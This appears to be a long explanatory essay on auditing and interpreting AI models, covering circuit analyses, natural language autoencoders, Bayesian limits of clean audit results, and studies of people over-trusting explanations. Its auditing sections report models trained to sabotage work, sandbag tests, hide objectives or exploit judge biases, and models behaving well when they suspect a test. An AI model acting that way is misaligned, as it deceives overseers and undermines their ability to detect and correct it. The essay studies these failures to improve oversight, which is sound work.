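A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked and proposed an account that combines the two. They also applied a stricter test, which Gross and colleagues had already used on a different task. A correct explanation should make it possible to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every question, so they turned each explanation into a program that computes such a guarantee. They trained 100 networks, which answered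 essentially every question correctly. The program based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that a full check takes, but nothing useful for roughly half of them. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks do not have the structure the account describes, which is a real example of misspecification.

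Wu and colleagues repeated the deliberate breakages on a network for which the explanation by Stander and colleagues cannot be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. A wrong explanation can therefore pass these tests, so "confirmed by causal experiments" is a weaker endorsement than it sounds unless the experimenters also show that a false explanation would have failed. The stricter test can also reject a correct explanation. As Wu and colleagues concede, a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the translation into a program was too pessimistic.

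The reported observations about single units were correct, and all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier teams described. The problem was inferring from those properties how the units work together, because the available tests were consistent with more than one explanation. Theorists are still studying this question. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines, for all finite groups, which families of matrices networks learn and how they organise the structure inside each family.

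### One circuit analysis, run 15,840 ways

Those teams disagreed about an algorithm in front of other specialists. *Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Mahale, measures how often a similar disagreement would change a statement in a regulatory filing. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Analysts have studied this task for years, and published tools will return a circuit for it automatically.

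Using those tools involves choices. Mahale varied seven:

- the method for scoring how much each connection matters;
- the signal that replaces a connection's own when the analyst switches it off;
- the altered prompts that supply some of those replacement signals;
- the metric for judging how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour;
- the threshold that decides how large a circuit to keep;
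- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which decides which prompts enter the sample.

The options all came from published implementations and could be combined in 18,480 ways. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

Code turned each circuit into a structured statement of the kind that Annex IV of the EU's AI Act might call for. It recorded whether most of the circuit lay in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size, giving nine possible claims. Mahale published the code and finalized it before the main run, and did not use a language model for this step because its variability would have mixed with that of the circuits.

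Two numbers summarise the outcome. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, drawn at random, lead to different claims. If $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ the number that led to claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that led to the most common claim, $\pi^* = \max_c n_c / N$. Imagine ten analysts who examine one model. Seven report that a behaviour arises in the early layers, two say the late layers and one says the middle layers. Then

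$$F = 1 - \frac{7 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{10 \cdot 9} = 1 - \frac{44}{90} \approx 0.51, \qquad \pi^* = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7.$$

Seven out of ten sounds like broad agreement, yet two of these analysts picked at random would contradict each other about half the time.

In the experiment, two analyses gave different claims in 73.2% of pairs, where the maximum possible with nine claims is 88.9%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, in a circuit with many parts. The second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers, in a circuit with few parts. A regulator who received one of these claims in a filing would have no way to know that an equally qualified analyst could have submitted the other. Even the least detailed statement for a person affected by a decision, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

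Standardising any one of the seven choices helps less than one might hope. Circuit size, which is a result of the choices and not one of them, matters much more:

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Replacement signal | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

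Researchers often produce error bars by rerunning an analysis with new random seeds, but the random seed row shows that doing so here would have missed nearly all of the disagreement. The study's own interval around the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is similarly limited because it describes the uncertainty within this grid of choices and does not cover other models or tasks.

The rows for circuit size show that a third of the claims came from circuits of ten connections, and more than a quarter from circuits of ten thousand, out of 32,491 in the model. Part of the headline contradiction between "early" and "late" therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. Two auditors would still face the full disagreement in practice, because their choices determine the circuit size. But the 27.1% is the better measure of how often they would disagree about where the behaviour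 arises for reasons unrelated to size.

Mahale found that pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that different circuits are not interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism. The discovered circuits were not just noise, though. With size held fixed, they led to different claims in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

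The study covers one small, old model and one task, though a replication on a second model is planned. Because the other metrics produced most of the empty results, 52% of the surviving analyses used a metric that the design had assigned to 25%. The flip rate also gives every combination of choices equal weight, even though a competent analyst might never combine some choices that are each defensible alone. The software lacks some defensible methods, and including them would lower the rate if they mostly led to the most common claim, so the rate is not necessarily a lower bound, as Mahale calls it.

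### Sentences that rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders avoid circuits altogether and describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation (the whole list of numbers for one position in a text) and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original list. With $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor and $h$ for the activation, training adjusts both to minimise

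$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Both modules start as copies of the model under study, and at first the verbaliser writes nonsense. The developers therefore began by training the pair on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown it snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The notes that auditors read get their style from these imagined descriptions, including their confident remarks on what the model is considering. The developers acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

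The objective doesn't reward truth, only text that lets the reconstructor find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a false description can do this perfectly well. Similarly, "Meet me in the map room" gets a colleague to the right room even if the maps were removed years ago. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to *identify* the activation. Presenting it as proof that the text *describes* the activation correctly repeats the mistake made with the random network, where a sound measurement was used to support a claim about something else.

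Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out one worry, that the two modules might communicate in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. These tests don't show whether the text is true, because a paraphrase of a false sentence is still false.

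The verbaliser may also merely guess at the text that the model is processing and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such methods, and reports an experiment with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbaliser could not have copied the word from nearby text, because it never appears there, but it might have guessed the word from the hints.

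### How often the sentences are false, and how to check them

To measure how often the tool's output contained false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too erratic to test individual claims.

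These measurements cover claims about the input text, because a judge can look those up. The claims that matter in an audit are about the model, such as that it suspects a test or intends to mislead a grader, and nobody can look those up. Even a true claim may describe something the model never uses, as a probe's reading may. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim is true of the activation, and says explicitly that this does not show that the claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

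The developers therefore treat the sentences as leads and look for other evidence to corroborate them. In one case, a rigged calculator told Opus 4.6 that a sum came to 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The sentences suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the calculator ran. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the sentences suggested it had become fixed on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

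The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation would change the model's behavior. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. It switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The information in the explanation therefore had some effect on what the model did, though the other half of the attempts failed.

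Awareness of being tested is harder to corroborate because no one can observe what the model believes, so the team changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the percentages or left them unchanged. These results are decent evidence that the tool tracks something real, but the percentages are not meaningful in themselves. A transcript counts as "aware" if the tool detects suspicion at any one of 50 sampled positions, so sampling more positions would raise the count. The developers recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In one test, which tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool flagged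 fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's written output did.

Newer work has reduced the made-up claims but has not removed the underlying difficulty. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small model's tool a short final round of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the tool's sentences became vague and full of hedges. The judge could again check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's state. The tool did reveal some things that the model could not report itself. For example, the model identified an essay writer's native language more accurately when given the tool's sentences than when it read the essay.

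Bazzani and Mossing also found that all their measures improved during the first 100 training steps, but some declined over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving. A rising reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to how useful the sentences are for an audit. One measure barely moved after the early steps, whatever they changed. It tested whether the sentences reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, so that the model would have answered differently without it. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a separate study in which several activation-based methods, including this one, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than the transcript alone. For that kind of question, an auditor who can run the model should probably change the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

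## What does "we looked and found nothing" establish?

An alarming result gives other people something to check, as when Anthropic's team traced Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian reply to faulty training data. A search that finds nothing gives them nothing similar to check, and because it is the result a board hopes for, the board can easily read too much into it. Negative findings are therefore probably the most likely source of false reassurance. Barez and colleagues suspect that the field's most insidious risk is this kind of false confidence, where analysts clear the parts they examined while the danger lies elsewhere.

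How much a clean result should lower suspicion depends on how much of the model the analysts examined, how often their method flags flawed models (its sensitivity), how often it flags sound ones (its false-alarm rate), and how likely a flaw was before they looked (the prior probability).

### The calculation for the invented company

In tests, the invented company's method flagged 16 of the 20 models with a hidden goal (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 2 of the 20 without one (a false-alarm rate of 0.1). Suppose the board put the chance of a hidden goal at 10% before the search. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the method would flag 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 90 of the 900 models without a hidden goal, leaving 810 unflagged. So 20 of the 830 unflagged models, or 2.4%, would have a hidden goal.

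Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. With $\pi$ for the prior chance, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.02}{0.83} \approx 0.024.$$

The sensitivity of 0.8 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 flawed test models. The exact 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 0.56 to 0.94. A method with a true sensitivity of 0.56 would catch 16 or more of the 20 in only about one in forty such tests. The table repeats the count for several sensitivities. In every row, 810 sound models come out clean.

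| Sensitivity | Flawed models that come out clean, of 100 | All models that come out clean | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (upper end of the interval) | 6 | 816 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 (as measured) | 20 | 830 | 2.4% |
| 0.56 (lower end of the interval) | 44 | 854 | 5.2% |
| 0.4 (half the measured rate) | 60 | 870 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 (equal to the false-alarm rate) | 90 | 900 | 10% |

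In the bottom row, the method flags flawed models no more often than sound ones, so a clean result shouldn't change the board's estimate of the chance of a flaw. The same would be true if both rates were 80%, so readers can't interpret a sensitivity without the false-alarm rate. Once sensitivity is well above the false-alarm rate, the exact false-alarm rate makes little difference to a clean result. Two false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true rate as high as 32%, which would raise the chance of a flaw after a clean result only from 2.4% to 3.2%.

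The prior matters much more. With the measured rates, a director who started at 1% should end at 0.2%, and one who started at 50% should end at 18%. The search cannot provide the prior, so someone has to argue for it on other grounds. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 does this in a separate section, "Prior expectations", based on experience with earlier models and on what the training rewards.

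### How much did the analysts search?

The calculation assumes that the analysts searched the model awaiting release as thoroughly as they had searched the test models. If they examined every feature of each test model but only 1,000 of the million in this one, the sensitivity of 0.8 no longer applies. Let $c$ be the chance that the part they examined contains the signs of a hidden goal, if there is one. When it does not, the method can flag the model only by accident, at the false-alarm rate, so the sensitivity of the whole search is

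$$s_{\text{search}} = c\,s + (1 - c)\,f.$$

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after analysing 30% of a model's computations. With $c = 0.3$, the chance of flagging a model that has a hidden goal is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$, so a clean result lowers the board's estimate only from 10% to 7.8%. If a hidden goal showed up in a single feature and the analysts picked their thousand features at random, $c$ would be 0.001 and the estimate would stay at about 10%.

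In practice, analysts choose features whose labels suggest deception or concealment rather than picking at random, which raises $c$ by an unknown amount. In another hypothetical case from the same survey, a team examines the thousand features most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses features with harmless-looking labels that also contribute to deception. The share of features examined is therefore a poor estimate of $c$, since a well-chosen tenth of a percent might be enough and a badly chosen half might miss the flaw. A better approach is to search the test models in exactly the same way as the real model, using the same rule for choosing features. The measured sensitivity then includes the effect of partial coverage, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

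Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into two coverage failures with their tool, which turns activations into sentences. In the blackmail test, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading did because the 50 sampled positions came from responses thousands of word fragments long, and even the positions next to a written remark about testing showed nothing. The second failure came from the choice of layer. When the team looked for a motive that researchers had trained into a smaller model, a version of the tool that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, but versions that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the odd habits it produced. An auditor with only the later layer could have sampled every position and still missed the motive.

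Some searches, including those that use sparse autoencoders, examine a simplified copy of the model. Barez and colleagues point out that the copy may compute its answers differently, so a mechanism missing from the copy could still exist in the model. Analysts can then say only that they did not find the mechanism in the copy.

The survey recommends stating the limits of a search in the claim itself, including the fraction examined, the tools used and what those tools are known to miss. For the invented company, the line on the slide might become: "We examined 1,000 of about a million features, chosen by their labels, and the method flagged none." This is accurate and much harder to misread as "there is no hidden goal". But a director still can't judge from it how worried to be, because nobody can turn "1,000 of a million" into a probability. For that, the director also needs the results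 of the trial on test models: "On test models searched the same way, the method caught 16 of 20 hidden goals and raised 2 false alarms in 20."

### How auditors have done on models with planted flaws

Real trials of this kind exist, but they are few and most are small. In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model it had trained to exploit errors in the automated judge that scores answers during training, and to hide this. The training data included an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of such judges, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Three of four teams uncovered the objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success depended crucially on access to the training data. The game included only one model, which was flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the same teams would have judged a sound model to be flawed.

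In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models as well as flawed ones. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two flawed models, which deliberately underperformed on tests, and three sound models, which did not but had distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the five models with transcripts, prompts and probes. It flagged all three sound models and one flawed model, and the only model it cleared was the other flawed one. The probes pointed correctly to one of the flawed models, but they also responded to the distracting habits. In a further 80 hours, the team could also train the models. It caught the flawed model it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

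Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026 with models that were easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A human auditor then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it did not test white-box methods. Catching three out of three saboteurs is also limited evidence of high sensitivity, since the exact 95% confidence interval starts at 0.29.

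On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, and some conversations contained open statements of intent. But the overall summary for the other two models left this evidence out, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The human auditor caught them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A board that received only the summary would have read a reassuring account of both models, despite clear evidence of sabotage in their records.

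*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russian interests. An AI agent questioned each model using one extra tool at a time and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied opening texts for the target to continue, raised that to 58%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the models trained hardest against confessing.

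Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and was then penalised for confessing. A method's sensitivity therefore depends on how the flaw got into the model, so an auditor cannot look up a single figure. *AuditBench* cannot provide a false-alarm rate either, because all of its models are flawed and the agent must submit ten guesses whatever it finds.

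Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own tool on the model family from the 2025 game, this time with an AI agent as the auditor and a stricter question. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the judge's biases, not just list its odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents without the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the tool, and under 3% with other interpretability tools instead. That is a large relative improvement, but most runs still failed on a model with a known flaw. If those rates applied elsewhere, and the agent never raised a false alarm, one failed run would lower a suspicion of 10% only to about 9%. Repeated runs would help less than one might expect, because an agent that reads the wrong layer once will read it every time. The test was also a hard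 one, since finding the underlying motive is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

### Pando: do white-box tools add anything to asking questions?

A white-box tool can look effective when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool adds from what asking would reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or whether to break a safety policy when oversight is weak. Each case lists ten facts, and each model follows a secret rule that uses one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to explain their true rule when asked, a third to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in explaining themselves.

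An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with one additional source of information, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a white-box readout can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the model's decision on it and $W$ the readout. For the best possible predictor,

$$0 \le \text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

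where $I$ measures how much the readout reveals about the decision beyond what the predictor already has. If the readout only repeats what the model would admit, $I$ is zero and so is the gain.

The table shows how often the agent's predictions were right, averaged over rules of different lengths.

| What the agent received | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
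| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked better than any white-box tool. When it did not, relevance patching, which estimates how much each input fact affects the answer, added about four or five points. A simpler tool of the same kind added about three. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which shows a model's predictions at its intermediate layers, gave no reliable benefit. On rules that used four facts, every approach scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

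A closer analysis of the car-buying models explains the difference. Relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the secret rule. Logit lens scores depended far more on which fact it was, and scores from sparse autoencoder features barely reflected the rule at all. A tool whose scores barely reflect the rule produces much the same readout whether or not a model uses a fact it shouldn't. Its sensitivity is therefore close to its false-alarm rate, and a clean readout is almost no evidence that the model doesn't use the fact.

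*Pando* measures prediction, so it does not give a detection rate for use in Bayes' rule. The models are also small, the rules are artificially tidy, and the agent could not choose which cases to ask about. Zhong and colleagues treat the weak results as a lower limit on how hard real auditing is, since the tools struggled even under favourable conditions. Later work makes that less certain. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the car-buying models and found that the training had damaged them. They scored 86% as well as the original model on general conversation, but only 47% as well on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained them by a gentler method, the logit lens's usefulness improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of *Pando*'s poor results for that tool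 may therefore reflect damaged models.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Nobody has measured how often a search finds flaws that arise during ordinary training, which are the ones an auditor wants to know about. Flaws planted for testing may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, while a flaw from ordinary training could be more spread out.

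Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this suspicion with harmless oddities, such as steering any talk of food towards Italian dishes. They trained 61 small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that, within each family, the oddity showed about equally often. Even so, detection by four white-box tools varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed examples of the oddity into the model's original training data, often made it harder to detect than the usual method of training on the examples afterwards. The oddity was generally much harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

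The damage that Wang and colleagues found can have the opposite effect, making a planted flaw harder to read than a natural one. So a sensitivity measured on planted flaws can be too high or too low. The spread in *AuditBench* and the results from realistic training make it safer to assume it is too high, but the 0.4 in the table above is illustrative, not an estimate of the correction.

If a flawed model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a behavioural audit will pass it about as often as a sound one, as the bottom row of the table shows. Treutlein and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their trial, along with sabotage subtle enough to pass for honest mistakes. According to Anthropic's summary, the tool that translates activations into sentences found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of conversations in a test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems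 in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary use.

Developers sometimes mention this limit only when reporting bad results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that used 16 constructed scenarios to measure how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. It cautions that the audits do not establish that the model would do this in deployment, partly because the model may recognise the scenarios as artificial. That is fair, but the caution applies at least as strongly to the scenarios in which the model did nothing wrong, since it may have suspected a test and behaved well for that reason.

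### When a clean result is good evidence

A clean result is still useful. In the invented company, it lowered the estimated chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 2.4%, and even at the lower end of the interval it lowered that chance by almost half. A director would also be wrong to dismiss the search because "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." When a method would probably have found a flaw, failing to find it is evidence that the flaw isn't there, and the two measured rates determine how strong that evidence is.

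The evidence is strongest when the claim covers only the kinds of flaws the trial tested. Anthropic's January test supports the claim that its audit would probably expose a model that sabotages the company openly, provided a human reads the worst conversations. A clean result from that audit is good evidence against open sabotage but weak evidence against careful sabotage. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 reflects the same distinction by separating what the alignment assessment found from the argument that the model could not have undermined the assessment.

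A second method can add a lot if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose the invented company had another method with the same error rates. If the two methods made their errors independently, only 4 of the 100 flawed models and 729 of the 900 sound ones would pass both, so a model that passed both would have a 0.5% chance of being flawed. If the second method missed exactly the same flawed models as the first, that chance would stay at about 2.5%. The company can find out which case it is closer to by running both methods on the same 20 flawed test models and counting how many pass both.

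## Do explanations make people trust a system more than they should?

If the directors of the invented company received the method's detection rates, they could work out how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing. They are more likely to receive an explanation, such as a chart of the factors behind a model's decisions or a paragraph about what its features do. People usually hope that explanations will help readers trust a sound system and doubt a faulty one. The main experiments testing this were done between 2018 and 2024, mostly with small models, and the readers were lay people or data scientists. In several of them, explanations made people more willing to accept the system's output, including its mistakes. Explanations helped mainly when readers could check them easily or already knew what fault to look for.

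### Data scientists who misread their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who should be good at reading explanations. They first asked six data scientists what problems they often met when building models. They then built those problems into a study using models that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might fill in missing values. The models' income predictions then spiked at age 38.

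Eleven practitioners at a large technology company each used one of two popular tools to explore the data. InterpretML builds a model simple enough that each input's effect can be plotted separately. SHAP takes a more complicated model and scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The table shows how many people noticed each problem.

| Problem | Question to the practitioners | Noticed it |
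|---|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | How does age relate to income? | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment entered under three names | How does type of employer relate to income? | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate columns | How does each column relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | How do working hours relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Would the model work well on current data? | 10 of 11 |
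| Too few cases to diagnose the model's errors | How would you improve the model, given 20 of its errors? | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests. Even by this generous standard, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. They did best when the question hinted at the problem, and worst when they had to notice something odd in a chart. They were fairly confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. One participant saw the spike at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

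The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% could accurately describe what its score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all. Roughly half the participants saw charts scrambled so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicion. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

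More experienced participants, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. This is a correlation, but it suggests that knowing how to read a chart gives people some protection against trusting a system too much. People also read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

Neither part of this work included people without tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. A group of 25 worked without ready-made explanations and answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for the group using InterpretML and 42% for the group using SHAP. Groups using two interactive dashboards, which let them change a case and see how the prediction changed, did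 no better, at 41% and 42%. People without tools took about 20 minutes on average, with enormous variation, while every other group took between three and five.

Two of the five options counted as correct on each question, so someone choosing at random would have scored 40%. The groups with tools scored only slightly higher, but they often chose the wrong answer that looked most obvious in the chart, so they were not guessing. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. When a clear chart quickly gives them such an answer, they stop looking. The researchers had hoped that interactive features would make people think longer, but the dashboards demanded more mental effort without improving the answers.

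With about 25 people in each group, the gap of 15 to 18 percentage points, less than one question in five, is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Hints also showed the first group how to produce some explanations themselves, and its members wrote more code and read more documentation. The experiment therefore partly compares ready-made charts with hands-on analysis, not just explanations with no explanations. Boards and regulators nearly always get ready-made explanations.

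### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people spot a model's faults more easily when they can see how it works. They asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which was a simple weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

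The test included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Anyone who saw the weight for bathrooms could have worked out why. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who did not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights did worse than those who saw only the prediction.

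When the model had only two inputs, showing people its weights did help them predict its output. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and being able to predict its output may even have made their own estimates worse for the unusual apartments, because they already had the model's inflated price in mind.

The other two experiments suggest how to remove the harm. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw the weights corrected the bad prices about as well as those who did not. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and showing the weights again did detectable harm, but only to people who had not seen the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the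 extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The evidence is stronger for the warning than for estimating first, because the warning was randomly assigned within one experiment, while the benefit of estimating first shows up only in a comparison between experiments.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and an AI reach better answers together. Several earlier studies had reported that they do, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it raises their score, whether or not they understand the AI.

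The team therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Around 100 people in each condition completed each task. Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the answer.

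The AI's help raised accuracy on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but adding explanations brought no detectable gain over showing only the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw the words behind the AI's answer. Even explanations written by one of the researchers brought no significant gain. Explanations tended to improve people's answers when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions but about five percentage points more accurate on book reviews. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less.

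An unchanged average can hide a large rise in overreliance, which means accepting a system's wrong answers. On a yes-or-no task, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $g$ the rise in how often people accept its right answers, and $b$ the rise in how often they accept its wrong ones. An explanation then changes people's accuracy by

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,b.$$

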